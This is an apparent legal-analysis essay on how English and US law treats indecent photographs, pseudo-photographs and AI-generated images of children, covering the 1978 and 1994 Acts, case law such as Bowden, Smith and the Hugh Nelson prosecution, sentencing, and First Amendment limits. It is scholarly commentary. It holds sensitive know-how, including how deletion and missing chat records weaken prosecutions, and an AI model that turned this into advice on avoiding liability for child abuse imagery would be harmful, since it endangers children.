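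In *R v Bowden* (1999), the Court of Appeal looked back on this decision and described the 1978 definitions as wide enough to include a technology that nobody had anticipated. The earlier court had read "copy" to cover something new, as Lord Steyn did a year later with "bodily harm". The extension was fairly easy, because a photocopy of an indecent print was plainly a copy in 1978, and a file that yields the same print serves the same purpose.

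This reasoning covers only copies of indecent photographs of children, however. If somebody uses a computer to put a child's face on an adult's body, the result contains parts of two photographs, but neither was an indecent photograph of a child. The composite is therefore not a copy of one, and no reading of "copy" would have brought it within the Act.

### What Parliament feared

Parliament had closed that gap before the Court of Appeal ruled on Fellows. In December 1993 a Home Office minister, David Maclean, told the Commons that the government would extend the law to "simulated child pornography manufactured on computer" (Hansard (1993)). The following month the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, opened the debate on the Criminal Justice and Public Order Bill. He spoke briefly about computer pornography, calling it "a particular threat". He promised that the Bill would put it beyond doubt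 that images of children on computer disks were photographs, and that it would leave no "legal loophole for paedophiles who create indecent images of children" by computer (Hansard (1994)).

The first promise was to clarify the law and the second was to extend it. The later decision in *Fellows* showed that the courts could have clarified the law without new legislation.

On 10 February David Trimble, a Northern Ireland MP, credited the provisions to a campaign by the Conservative backbencher Ann Winterton. He complained that they did not apply in Northern Ireland, although computer material could easily travel there (Hansard). Ministers added Northern Ireland by amendment in April (Hansard).

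Meanwhile the Commons Home Affairs Committee, encouraged by the Home Office, had spent several months studying computer pornography. About a week before its report was due, Howard announced further proposals, including one to extend the definition of "publication" in the obscenity laws to cover sending material from one computer to another. In *Obscenity laws to be extended to computers*, Boggan (1994) reported that some members were angry that Howard had pre-empted them, but Boggan expected the committee to recommend much the same. Howard said that people who trade in pornography were "exploiting new technology and challenging the law whenever possible". The committee's report came out within days. On 23 February, about three days after its publication, Lord Elton suggested in the House of Lords that technology was already overtaking it (Hansard).

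Ministers said little about why a picture should be illegal when no child had been abused to make it. Akdeniz gives two reasons. The first is that a defendant could claim that his pictures were composites, and the prosecution might be unable to prove that a real child had taken part. The second is that the maker might go on to abuse children. A detective inspector who headed a vice squad told Akdeniz in March 1996 that the police regarded anybody who created or possessed such pictures as a future child abuser. On that view, the offence punishes a kind of preparation. Kahn (2000), in the Police Journal, likewise thought that section 84 served the law's aim of stopping material that might lead to abuse, not its other aim of protecting the children in the pictures.

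Akdeniz had doubts about this. He wrote that no child takes part in making a pseudo-photograph, so the justification has to lie in some separate danger, such as an abuser using the picture to draw in other children. The detective was stating a belief, and Akdeniz cites no figures for it. The argument from proof is much stronger, and it fits the words Parliament chose. A defendant can confuse a court about whether the child was real only if the picture could pass for a photograph. If Parliament had mainly been concerned about the luring of children, it would have had no good reason to leave out drawings until 2009.

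### Section 84, clause by clause

Section 84 of the *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994* is a definitional amendment to the 1978 Act.

The first change added the verb "to make". A composite picture is not taken with a camera, so the offence became to take, permit to be taken, or make an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child. In *Bowden*, the Court of Appeal read "make" broadly, as "to cause to exist", so the offence also covers people who only download such pictures.

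The second is the new term "pseudo-photograph", which means "an image, whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", that appears to be a photograph. The definition covers images made by any method, including scissors and glue, as long as the result looks like a photograph. It doesn't require a real child or a source photograph. Because only the image's appearance matters, a definition from 1994 can apply to generative models that its drafters had not imagined.

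The third insertion extends the definition of a photograph to data on a disc, or in other electronic storage, that is "capable of conversion into a photograph", and a parallel clause covers pseudo-photographs. A file therefore counts even if nobody has opened it. The 1994 text of the parallel clause mistakenly treated data as an indecent pseudo-photograph if it could be converted into *any* pseudo-photograph. Parliament has since amended the clause so that the data must be convertible into an indecent one.

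The wording does not quite rule out treating a generative model itself as stored data of this kind, since a computer can produce a pseudo-photograph from it. But "conversion" suggests data that represent a particular picture, as Fellows's files did, and a model contains no finished picture that a user could open. Ministers have preferred a separate offence for such tools.

The last part of the section deals with age. A composite may combine a ten-year-old's face with a grown woman's body, so the person shown has no true age. The law therefore treats a picture as showing a child if it gives that impression. If some of the physical characteristics are an adult's, the picture still counts as showing a child when that is the "predominant impression".

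This test does not apply to an ordinary photograph, so a defendant can answer the charge by proving that the woman in his photograph was twenty-five. A person who never existed has no real age to prove, so the jury can only judge the impression the image gives. Parliament later raised the age limit from sixteen to eighteen, which makes the test harder to use. A jury can say with confidence that an invented figure looks eight, but whether it looks seventeen or eighteen is close to a meaningless question, and a jury in doubt should acquit. The courts do not admit expert evidence to help jurors judge a child's age in these cases.

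The same section added pseudo-photographs to the 1988 possession offence, and the 1994 Act for the first time allowed courts to imprison people for possession.

### Two photographs and some sticky tape

The first serious test of the definition concerned an image made without a computer. A man named Goodland had taped a piece cut from a photograph of an unclothed young woman to a photograph of a clothed girl of about ten. The tape worked as a hinge, so he could fold the piece over the girl's photograph or turn it away. Magistrates in Bristol convicted him of making an indecent pseudo-photograph.

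In March 2000 the Divisional Court allowed his appeal in *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions; Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions*. Neither photograph was illegal by itself, and the two taped together did not appear to be a photograph. The law firm Swan Turton reports that the court also urged the Director of Public Prosecutions to take more care before consenting to such "pitiful" cases, in which a defendant might receive a small fine but would have to register with the police as a sex offender for five years.

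The court also remarked that a photocopy of the item might be a pseudo-photograph. Although the copier adds nothing to the content, the photocopy would be a single flat image, and the definition concerns images. According to Swan Turton's summary, this would be so even though the photocopy would plainly not look like a genuine photograph. If that is right, a picture can "appear to be a photograph" even when any viewer can see that it is fake. The court did not need the remark to decide the case, so it does not bind later courts. It matters for AI because synthetic pictures often contain a giveaway, such as a hand with six fingers, and on this view the mistake would not take the picture outside the definition.

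### An AI image that looks like a photograph

A realistic AI image of an invented child is, by contrast, an easy case. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* tells prosecutors in England and Wales to consider whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. If so, they should charge it as a photograph or pseudo-photograph, however it was made. The guidance expressly mentions AI images. The printing test also fits the remark in *Goodland*, since printing, like photocopying, preserves only how the image looks.

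The definition also removes the problem of proof that troubled people in 1994. The offence covers a photograph "or pseudo-photograph", so the prosecution need not show which it has. Claiming that the images came from a generative model is therefore not a defence. The prosecutors' guidance also mentions that software can now make a real photograph look AI-generated, but this should not help a defendant either. English law differs sharply here from American law, because the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a comparable "appears to be" clause in 2002.

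Investigators who want to find the child still face a problem of proof. Police forces share a database of known images, and software matches seized files against it, which spares officers from viewing the same picture again. A newly generated picture matches nothing, so somebody has to look at it, grade it and try to work out whether the child exists. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that takes reports of such material, confirmed 245 reports of AI-generated abuse imagery in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. Greater Manchester Police helped set up a pilot of software for detecting AI images, with mixed results so far.

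### A cartoon-like picture of a real child

An image of a real child is harder to classify when nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Suppose a man uses software to turn a neighbour's school photograph into an indecent picture in the style of a video game. Under the 1994 definition, the picture would have been neither a photograph nor a pseudo-photograph, even though the child is real and perhaps recognisable.

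Parliament covered this case in 2008 by adding subsection (4A) to section 7, which is headed *Interpretation*. Under it, a photograph includes "a tracing or other image", made by electronic or any other means, that meets two conditions:

- it is not itself a photograph or pseudo-photograph;
- it is "derived from the whole or part of a photograph or pseudo-photograph", or from a combination of them.

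Stored data that can be converted into such an image counts too, and the impression test for age applies. The drafting is odd because "photograph" includes such an image only if it is not itself a photograph. Unlike the 1994 test, which concerns how an image looks, the 2008 test concerns where it came from. The source does not have to be indecent, so a holiday photo is enough if the finished image is indecent.

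Goodland would probably find it harder to defend himself today. His taped papers did not look like a photograph, but a prosecutor could call them an image derived from a combination of two photographs. He could still reply that he had only put two photographs side by side and had not derived an image from them.

The word "derived" is hard to apply to images made by generative models. The text refers to "a photograph", or a combination of photographs, and gives a tracing as its example, which suggests that an image must derive from particular pictures that somebody could in principle identify. A looser reading would cover everything an image model draws, because developers train these models on huge numbers of pictures, many of them photographs. On that reading, an AI cartoon of an invented child would be a photograph in law, while the same cartoon drawn by hand would not.

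English courts also have an old rule, from an 1887 case cited in *Goodland*, that they should adopt a reasonable reading of a penal statute if it avoids the penalty. Much like lenity in America, the rule helps a defendant only if the judges find the statute ambiguous. Bowden's lawyer relied on it and lost because the judges found nothing ambiguous in the word "make".

### Prohibited images

The rules on photographs and pseudo-photographs do not cover pictures that neither look like photographs nor are derived from them, such as drawings, cartoons, manga and much computer-generated imagery. For these, Parliament created a new offence in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, possessing a "prohibited image" of a child, instead of widening the definition of "photograph" again. The new offence is narrower and carries lighter penalties. It excludes photographs, pseudo-photographs and derived images,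 so the two sets of rules do not overlap and prosecutors must choose the right one. The main differences are as follows, with maximum sentences as they stood in 2024.

| | Indecent photographs, pseudo-photographs and derived images | Prohibited images |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Taking, making, distributing, showing, advertising, possessing | Possessing |
| Content | Indecent, by an objective standard | Pornographic, obscene in character, and showing sexual activity or intimate parts |
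| Maximum prison term | 10 years, or 5 for possession alone | 3 years |
| Sex offender registration | Automatic on conviction | Only for adults with a sentence of two years or more |

A person who draws a prohibited image therefore commits this offence by possessing the drawing, not by creating it. If they send it to others, prosecutors can use the obscenity laws, which have covered electronic transmission since 1994.

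The difference in severity makes some sense, because a drawing that depicts no real person injures no particular person, so the reason for punishing it has to be one of the more speculative ones that Akdeniz discussed. But two pictures that look alike can be punished very differently.

### The case of Hugh Nelson

This happened in the prosecution of Hugh Nelson, a man in his twenties from Bolton. Beckie Rackham, of Greater Manchester Police's media office, describes the case in a College of Policing magazine (Rackham (2025), in *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*). The National Crime Agency came across Nelson during an inquiry into AI and online child exploitation, and the Manchester force identified him by tracing payments from his customers. Customers in many countries sent him ordinary photographs of children, such as holiday or school pictures. Most of these customers were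 the children's fathers, uncles, family friends or neighbours. Nelson, who had no earlier experience of graphic design, used commercial 3D software with an AI feature to make sexual images resembling each child, which he sold or published in online chat rooms.

The images looked like cartoons. Under the prosecutors' printing test they were not pseudo-photographs, and police would normally have classed them as prohibited images. The investigators thought that charging him only with possessing prohibited images would be a "disservice to the victims", given how extreme the images were and that a real child was behind them. They turned to subsection (4A) and agreed with the Crown Prosecution Service on how to sort the files:

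1. Where police could follow the chain from a real photograph to the finished image, they would treat it as an indecent photograph.
2. Where they did not have the photograph, but chat messages or digital traces showed that the image came from one, they would do the same.
3. They would treat any other image as an indecent photograph only if it looked like one, and otherwise as a prohibited image.

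The second step is bold because it allows a charge when nobody has found the photograph. It still seems sound, because the Act requires that the image derive from a photograph but does not require the prosecution to produce that photograph. A jury could infer that the photograph existed from a message in which a customer sends it. Rackham considers the chat records the most important evidence in the case, because they also led police to the children. The software's developers helped by explaining what traces the AI feature leaves in a file.

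Police classed 1,807 images that Nelson had made, and 119 that he had distributed in eight chats, as indecent photographs. They could class another 1,391 images on his devices only as prohibited images, a lesser category, because they could trace no source photograph. These were about 43 per cent of the images he had made or kept, and many of them may well have shown real children too. The share would have been larger if Nelson had deleted his messages. Under any rule based on an image's origin, the charge depends on how good the defendant's records are. A rule based on appearance would avoid this problem, but it would have put Nelson's whole collection in the lesser category.

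Nelson pleaded guilty to offences that included making, distributing and possessing indecent images of children, and a Crown Court judge sentenced him in October 2024. Rackham puts the sentence at more than 20 years, while press reports at the time gave 18 years in prison. The higher figure may include an extended period of supervision after release, which English judges can add to a prison term.

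Rackham overstates the outcome of the Nelson case in calling it a "landmark ruling" and saying that it is now "stated case law" that non-realistic images derived from photographs of real children count as indecent images. Crown Court decisions do not bind other courts, and because Nelson pleaded guilty, nobody argued the point. Fellows and Bowden also pleaded guilty, but only after the trial judge in each case had ruled against them on the law. Both then appealed, so the Court of Appeal had to decide what the Act meant. The Nelson case did establish a charging practice that police and prosecutors elsewhere can copy.

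The practice would probably survive a challenge on facts like Nelson's. Subsection (4A) had been in the Act for well over a decade, so he could hardly claim unfair surprise, and software that transfers a face from a photograph takes "part of a photograph" in a fairly literal sense. A defendant who only looked at a child's photograph and then shaped a figure by hand to resemble her would have a better argument. He could say that the figure resembles the photograph but is not derived from it, and that "tracing" implies a mechanical transfer from one picture to the other. The prosecution would answer that the subsection covers images made by means "of whatever nature". If the court agreed with the defendant, the picture would be a prohibited image, even if the girl was easily recognisable.

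## What counts as making or possessing an AI image

After showing that a picture falls within the 1978 Act, a prosecutor must still prove that the defendant did something with it. For users of generative models, the most important verbs are "make" and "possess". Parliament added "make" in 1994 to target people who assemble fake photographs, but within eight years the courts had applied it to people who opened an e-mail attachment or looked at a web page. Under those rulings, a user who asks a model for an illegal picture has very little room to argue that they did not make it.

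### From creating to copying

Jonathan Bowden took his hard drive to a computer firm for repair, and the repairer found indecent pictures of boys on it. Bowden told the police that he had downloaded them for his own use and printed some, and that he had not known this was illegal. According to O'Hanlon (1999), in *Friday Law Report*, Bowden's barrister made two arguments. The first was that, grammatically, a person could "take" a photograph or "make" a pseudo-photograph, but there was no offence of making a photograph. The second was that "make" meant "create", because the Act had always been aimed at people who actively create the material.

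The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments and gave "make" its dictionary meaning, to cause to exist. Under section 7 a copy of a photograph is itself a photograph, so a person who copies one has caused a photograph to exist. The judges also accepted the prosecution's point that the Act was aimed at the spread of such pictures as well as their creation, since downloading one from a foreign website adds to the material in Britain.

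The reading in *Bowden* fits the wording of the offence, since people do talk about making a copy, but it fits the history less well. Michael Howard had spoken in 1994 of people who "create" such images by computer, and private possession had been a separate, lesser offence since 1988. After *Bowden*, nearly everyone who had knowingly saved such an image digitally had also committed the more serious offence of making one.

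The Director of Public Prosecutions then tried to extend the meaning of "making" in *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions*, decided together with Goodland's case. The defendant had deliberately saved some pictures in a directory, which was making under *Bowden*. His browser had automatically saved others in a cache, a store of recently visited pages, and he did not know the cache existed. The Director argued that he had made those pictures too, because the offence required no intention.

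Lord Justice Simon Brown refused to extend the offence of making to accidental copying. He thought it "problematic enough" that the offence covered deliberate copying, given that it had no statutory defence at the time. If accidental copying counted as well, the same facts would prove both possession and the more serious offence of making. The charge of possessing the cached pictures also failed. A man who knows he has a bag may possess the gun inside it without knowing about the gun, but Atkins did not know that the cache existed.

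### Attachments, browsing and pop-ups

Two years later the Court of Appeal had to decide what a user must know to be guilty. Graham Smith had opened an e-mail attachment, and Mike Jayson had viewed pictures online that his browser cached. According to CaseMine's *REGINA v. Smith*, a summary of the judgment, Smith argued that a broad reading of the law would criminalize people who innocently open unsolicited attachments. The prosecution answered that his e-mails showed he had in effect asked for the pictures.

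The Act covers data "stored" on a disc or by other electronic means. Jayson argued that storing something implies keeping it for later, whereas the pictures on his screen existed only in the computer's working memory and he did not intend to keep them. Lord Brandon had used much the same reasoning to acquit Gold and Schifreen in 1988. The court rejected Jayson's argument because it read the definition as describing what counts as a photograph, which had no bearing on what the person making it had to intend.

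Both men lost. Under *Regina v Smith, Regina v Jayson*, the act of making must be deliberate, and the defendant must know that the result will be, or is likely to be, an indecent picture of a child. The picture need only appear on the screen "for whatever period of time", in the words of the LCCSA's note on the case. A person who opens an attachment without knowing what it is likely to contain commits no offence.

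*R v Harrison* (2007) also depended on what the defendant knew was likely. He regularly visited pornographic websites where illegal pictures sometimes appeared in pop-up windows he had not asked for. SCL's *Pop–ups and Child Pornography* (2007) reports that he knew this happened and knew his computer would save the pictures. His lawyer stressed that the pop-ups were automatic, an argument Mr Justice Cranston called novel. The court upheld the convictions. The jury had understood that it had to decide whether he knew that pop-ups were likely and that they were likely to contain illegal images.

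*Harrison* is consistent with *Atkins*. In both cases software did something the user had not specifically requested, but Atkins did not know what his computer was doing, while Harrison knew what to expect and kept visiting the sites.

### Possession, and why prosecutors prefer "making"

The Court of Appeal settled the separate test for possession in *R v Okoro (No 3)* (2018). Cyprian Okoro had received indecent images on WhatsApp. YJLC's case note *WhatsApp* records that he moved some of the messages into a password-protected "vault" app and that his phone automatically saved one image to its gallery. He said that the messages were unsolicited and that he thought he had deleted them.

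For possession, the prosecution must prove that the defendant had custody or control of the images, so that he could access them, and that he knew he had them. According to *Court of Appeal clarifies Meaning of 'Possession' in Indecent Images Prosecutions*, it is enough that he knew of a digital file or package of files that he could open, even if he did not know what the images showed. A defendant who did not know what was in the file must rely on a statutory defence, which he has to prove.

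Deleting an image usually ends possession of it. In *R v Porter* (2006), according to an LCCSA note, the court held that a person who can no longer retrieve a deleted image no longer has custody or control of it. Prosecutors therefore have to consider whether the suspect had the software and skill to recover the file, so an expert may still possess a deleted picture when a novice would not. In 2008, another LCCSA note reports, the court quashed Christopher Rowe's possession conviction because nobody had directed the jury to consider how his deletion of most of the pictures affected the question of his knowledge. Pearson (2010), a Crown Court judge who had handled scores of downloading cases, said that defences based on *Atkins* and *Porter* arose "quite frequently" and generally required expert evidence.

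Prosecutors can avoid most of this by charging the defendant with making the image.

| | Making (1978 Act) | Possession (1988 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Causing an image to exist, including by copying or displaying it | Having custody or control of an image, with the ability to access it |
| Knowledge | That it is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child | That he has the file |
| Main defences | Narrow ones for criminal justice staff, the security services and the regulator Ofcom | Legitimate reason; had not seen it and had no cause to suspect; unsolicited and not kept for an unreasonable time |
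| Effect of deletion | None, if the prosecution can prove the earlier act | Possession ends if he cannot retrieve the image |

The Crown Prosecution Service advises that possession charges are becoming rare and are best kept for clear cases, such as printed pictures or a labelled folder. "Making" also covers live streams, which often leave no trace on the device, and it carries a higher maximum sentence than possession. The CPS guidance goes rather far in saying that receiving an image through social media, "even if unsolicited", can be making. After *Smith*, that can be right only if the recipient acted deliberately and knew what was likely to arrive.

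### Asking for an illegal image

A user who asks a generative model for a realistic indecent picture of a child, and gets one, has almost certainly made a pseudo-photograph. He acted deliberately and knew what the result was likely to be, and his request produced a new picture. His case is easier to decide than Bowden's, since even Bowden's barrister accepted that creating an image was making it.

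A user can make an image by describing it to software that draws it. Jayson did nothing more than cause a computer to display something, and a photographer also leaves most of the work to a machine. Reeds Solicitors' *AI-Generated Indecent Images and UK Criminal Law*, an article by a firm that defends such cases, accepts that using AI does not automatically change the principle that a person who intentionally causes a computer to create an image has made it. A user who generates hundreds of pictures and looks at only a few has still made the rest, because *Smith* requires him to know what the images are likely to be but not to view them. If the service refuses to produce a picture, a prosecutor can allege at most an attempt.

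No English appeal court appears to have ruled on the point. Defendants in the early cases pleaded guilty, including Hugh Nelson and Neil Darlington. Darlington used AI to alter pictures of clothed girls and threatened to send them to the girls' families. Heart's *Paedophile who used AI in attempt to blackmail children* reports that the Court of Appeal later increased his one-year sentence, but his guilt was not in dispute.

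Ministers have assumed that prompting a model for an illegal image counts as making one, which has caused trouble for people who test models for safety. Hanson (2025), then a Home Office minister, wrote in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another peer, that companies were "legally blocked" from checking whether their models could produce such material, or ran a significant legal risk if they did. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a speaker in the House of Lords saying much the same that month. A tester has a good reason for the prompt, but "legitimate reason" is a defence to possessing or distributing an image, not to making one. Parliament responded in 2026 by allowing the government to create a defence for testers it authorises. The government's view of the law does not bind a court, but Parliament would have had little reason to act if prompting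 did not count as making.

### An image nobody asked for

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a family on a beach and the model returns something indecent. He has made the picture in the dictionary sense, because he caused it to exist, but under *Smith* he is not guilty of making it, because he did not know that such a result was likely. Reeds Solicitors add that the prosecution would have to show that his actions were a real cause of the result, which may be difficult if his request was vague and not sexual.

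The harder case is a user who asks for pornography involving adults from a model that sometimes draws people who look much younger. The first time this happens, he may be as innocent as someone who receives an unexpected attachment. If he repeats the request after seeing several such results, he is close to Harrison, who also wanted legal material and knew that illegal images tended to come with it. The court in *Smith* did not put a figure on "likely", so a jury would have no guidance between one illegal picture in two, which would surely be enough, and one in ten thousand, which surely would not. The user's history of requests and results would probably be the best evidence of what he expected.

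A user who asks a generative model for a lawful picture and receives an illegal one can still commit an offence by knowingly keeping it. He has a defence to possession if the picture was unsolicited and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Whether it was unsolicited is open to argument, since he did ask for a picture, though not for that one. The better view is that a request for something lawful does not solicit something unlawful. Otherwise the defence would rarely help users of generative models, which normally produce pictures only when asked.

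### Deleting the results

A user who requests illegal pictures, looks at them and deletes them at once has a reasonable answer to a charge of possession but none to a charge of making them, because the making offence was complete when the pictures appeared. He may have possessed them briefly, but under *Porter* his possession ended when he could no longer retrieve them.

The prosecution still has to prove that the pictures existed and what they showed. Investigators can sometimes recover traces of them from parts of a disk that the computer has marked as free. The Crown Prosecution Service advises prosecutors to use a suspect's search terms and their dates to show that he made such images deliberately. A written prompt is better evidence of intent than a search term because it describes what the user wanted in his own words. But it does not prove what the software generated, and without the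 picture a jury might be sure only of an attempt.

A defendant who deletes the pictures from his own computer may still possess them if an online service keeps copies in his account. If he knows that he can open them, the *Okoro* test seems to be satisfied wherever the files are stored, because the test depends on control and access.

Deletion can also help the innocent user in the previous example. If he immediately deletes an unwanted picture and changes his request, it is much easier to believe that he did not expect the picture.

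### Is the model itself an illegal image?

A generative model is stored on a computer as a very large file of numbers, which can produce a picture on request. The 1994 definition covers data "capable of conversion" into an indecent pseudo-photograph, so the file is arguably already an illegal image.

The argument for treating a model as an image begins with *Fellows*, where the court treated data on a disc as a copy of a photograph. Every image file is a set of numbers that a program must turn into a picture. The Act does not specify how the conversion must work, and the word "capable" suggests that it need not have happened yet. A model adapted to draw one particular child may serve an offender as well as an album of her pictures would, and it can spread just as easily.

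On the other side, "conversion" suggests data that already fix a particular picture, as Fellows's did. A model can produce countless pictures, and which one appears depends on the user's words and usually on chance. A jury would have no picture to look at when deciding whether the image was indecent or gave the impression of a child, and the court could not count the images or grade them for sentence.

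If a model counted as an indecent image of a child merely because it could produce one, many people who keep a general-purpose image model on their computers would possess an illegal image. They might escape liability by proving that they had no cause to suspect this, but Parliament probably did not mean to put them in that position in 1994. A court that found the wording ambiguous could apply the old rule favouring a reasonable reading that avoids the penalty.

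The argument that a model file is not itself a pseudo-photograph is stronger, and recent legislation supports it. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse images. The section defines the images separately, by reference to the older Acts, and "thing" includes a program and electronic information. If the model file were itself a pseudo-photograph, possessing it would already be a crime and the new offence would add little. The government's factsheet on the Act, published on 11 May, also describes these specially adapted models as "not currently illegal".

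Judges do not have to interpret a 1978 statute in light of a 2026 one, let alone a factsheet. But the new section was not yet in force when the 2026 Act was passed. A person prosecuted under the old law for merely possessing a model before the section took effect could cite the government's own statement that he was committing no crime, and it would be hard to argue that he should have foreseen a conviction. The position might be different if investigators showed that a model reliably reproduced one of the abuse photographs used to train it, because the file would then hold data representing a particular picture, much as Fellows's disc did.

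### Sentencing: production or possession

The courts have interpreted "make" so broadly that a defendant can be convicted of making an image whether they created it or only downloaded it. Judges distinguish the two at sentencing. Under the sentencing guideline in force since April 2014, they first grade the images from A, the most serious, to C, then decide whether the offender's conduct amounted to possession, distribution or production. They treat simple downloading as possession, even though the conviction is for making. For category A images, the starting point is one year in prison for possession and six years for production, where the range is four to nine years.

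The Court of Appeal first treated composite images as possession and later upheld treating one as production. In *R v Norval* (2015), it said that pseudo-photographs assembled from other people's images should count as possession, although the offender had technically produced them. In *R v Bateman* (2020), a different panel considered a man who had put a twelve-year-old relative's face on a picture of adults. His lawyer argued that the original picture was legal and did not record the abuse of a child. The judges, who had not been told about *Norval*, replied that an image can be partly downloaded and partly produced, and that the man had turned a lawful image into an unlawful one. They upheld its treatment as production.

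*R v Jaycock* (2024) resolved the conflict. Jaycock had superimposed children's faces on the bodies of adult women in pornographic pictures. The Public Defender Service's *Sentencing* reports that he had eleven images, eight in category A, and received three years and ten months. The Court of Appeal preferred *Bateman* and dismissed his appeal, holding that conduct that in effect creates a new indecent image should generally count as production. It kept *Norval*'s point that producing a pseudo-photograph is less serious than photographing the actual abuse of a child, so judges should consider a lower sentence within the production range.

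*Matthew Ness appears in key judgment in R v Jaycock* (2024), published by 5SAH, the chambers of Jaycock's barrister, criticises the reasoning. The *Bateman* judges had imagined a picture that begins as a possessed image and then becomes a produced one. But the source pictures in these cases were legal, so there was no illegal image to possess until the offender had combined them. On this view, the court kept the sharp division between possession and production that it claimed to reject, and only moved composites from one side to the other. The criticism seems fair, though it does not make the result wrong.

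A judge would probably treat generating an image from a prompt as production. The guideline's description of production includes making an image "at source", which fits a generated picture better than a composite, since nobody had the picture before the user asked for it. A defence lawyer could cite the remark in *Bateman* that judges should consider how much "creativity or production" went into the image, and argue that typing a sentence involves very little. But pressing a camera's shutter takes no more effort, and the decision in *Jaycock* depended on the existence of a new image. The user's best argument is for a reduced sentence, particularly if the child is invented. Someone who downloads the same picture after another person has generated it would fall into the possession category, where the starting point is one-sixth as long.

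That gap is uncomfortable beside the Court of Appeal's *R v Nilesh Goutam* (2026). Goutam had more than 15,000 indecent images, 4,005 of them in category A, including recordings of very young children being raped. He received 20 months after credit for pleading guilty, and the Court of Appeal suspended the sentence. Jaycock went to prison for more than twice as long over eleven composites. The guideline gives great weight to whether the offender is responsible for the image existing, following an older principle that an offence is worse the closer the offender is to the original abuse. But a composite or generated picture may involve no original abuse. The children whose faces Jaycock used were real, which justifies a substantial sentence, but it is harder to see why a user who generates a picture of no real child should face a starting point so far above that of a man who collects recordings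 of real rapes.

The charge also limits the sentence a judge can impose. In *R v Alexander Johnston* (2026), a former teacher had photographed a pupil before the 1978 Act came into force and kept the pictures for decades. He pleaded guilty to possession, but the trial judge sentenced him for production. The Court of Appeal reduced the sentence from 51 weeks to nine months, because taking the photographs had not been an offence under the Act at the time and a court cannot punish a person for a crime without convicting him of it. A user who prompts a model today cannot argue that the Act was not yet in force. But if prosecutors charge him only with possessing the result, his lawyer can cite *Johnston* against a sentence for producing it. This gives prosecutors another reason to charge him with making the image.

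## Images with no real child: the American constitutional limit

In England, a man who generates a realistic indecent picture of an invented child has made a pseudo-photograph, and it does not help him that the child never existed. In the United States that fact can decide the case. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech against Congress and the states, and American courts treat pictures as speech. A prosecutor therefore has to show that a picture belongs to one of the few kinds of speech the Constitution leaves unprotected. The two relevant kinds are obscenity and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made with real children, and a picture of an invented child can only qualify as obscenity.

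The U.S. Supreme Court developed both categories in cases about film reels and photographs. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, applied them to a man with a generative model on his laptop. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) allows the government to try him for making obscene pictures of invented children and for sending them to others, but not for keeping them at home. The judges thought they were bound by four Supreme Court rulings that are hard to reconcile and a fifth, from 2002, about virtual CSAM, meaning CSAM that depicts no actual child.

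### Obscenity and the privacy of the home

The Supreme Court's definition of obscenity comes from *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene only if it meets all three parts of the test:

- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, roughly a shameful or morbid one;
- the work shows sexual conduct, of a kind the law has specifically defined, in a patently offensive way;
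- the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

A film may be obscene in one district and lawful in another because community standards differ. Governments may punish people for making, selling or sending obscene works, but they have less power to punish people for merely owning them.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of eight-millimetre film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing obscene matter. The state argued that it could protect a person's mind from the effects of obscenity. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, saying that the state has no business telling a man what he may read or watch in his own home. It relied on the privacy of the home and on a right to receive information whatever its social worth, not on any merit in the films.

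The Court has since refused to extend *Stanley*. A person may keep an obscene film at home but has no right to buy one, import one for private use or carry one across a state border. A person can therefore hardly exercise the right unless somebody has first broken the law. In 1969 the lawbreaker was usually a seller. With a generative model, the person who keeps the image may also have made it, and the law treats making and keeping differently.

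### Why pictures of real children are different

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that CSAM depicting real children is a separate category that the Constitution does not protect, whether or not it is obscene. Ferber had sold an undercover policeman two films of young boys. The decision overturned a ruling by New York's highest court, which had held the state's law invalid because it also covered works that were not obscene, such as medical books.

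The Court gave several reasons. Preventing the sexual abuse of children is an objective "of surpassing importance". The films are a permanent record of the abuse, and their circulation adds to the harm. Selling them creates a motive to make more. Such pictures have very little value, if any, and excluding them from First Amendment protection was consistent with the Court's treatment of other kinds of speech. The reasons about the record and the sales both depend on a real child having been abused in front of a camera. They also explain why obscenity is the wrong test, since a work with serious artistic value can still involve the abuse of a child.

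Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), a man with four sexual photographs of adolescents in his home relied on *Stanley*. The Court said the cases were obviously different because Georgia had tried to protect Stanley's mind, whereas Ohio wanted to protect the children in the photographs by destroying the market for such pictures. Ohio could pursue that aim at every point in the chain, down to the final owner. The Court also mentioned evidence that abusers use such pictures to persuade other children to take part in sexual activity. That reason does not depend on whether the child pictured is real, because a convincing fake might persuade just as well. Congress adopted this reasoning in 1996.

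### The 1996 Act and the "appears to be" clause

Congress banned child pornography in 1977, but the ban covered only images of actual minors, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended it to any depiction, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be, of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct". Britain had adopted a similar test of appearance two years earlier. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Petitioners*, the American ban applied to shipping, distributing, receiving, reproducing, selling and possessing such images. Congress had found that the risk of grooming was "the same" whether an image showed a real child or a computer-generated one.

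The people who challenged the Act did not make CSAM. The O'Connor Institute's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* lists a trade association for the adult film industry, the publisher of a book about nudism, a painter of nudes and an erotic photographer. Education Week (2002) reported that the trade association disavowed child pornography but feared that the Act would apply to its own films. Because an adult actor who looks sixteen "appears to be" a minor, the Act covered him as well as digital figures.

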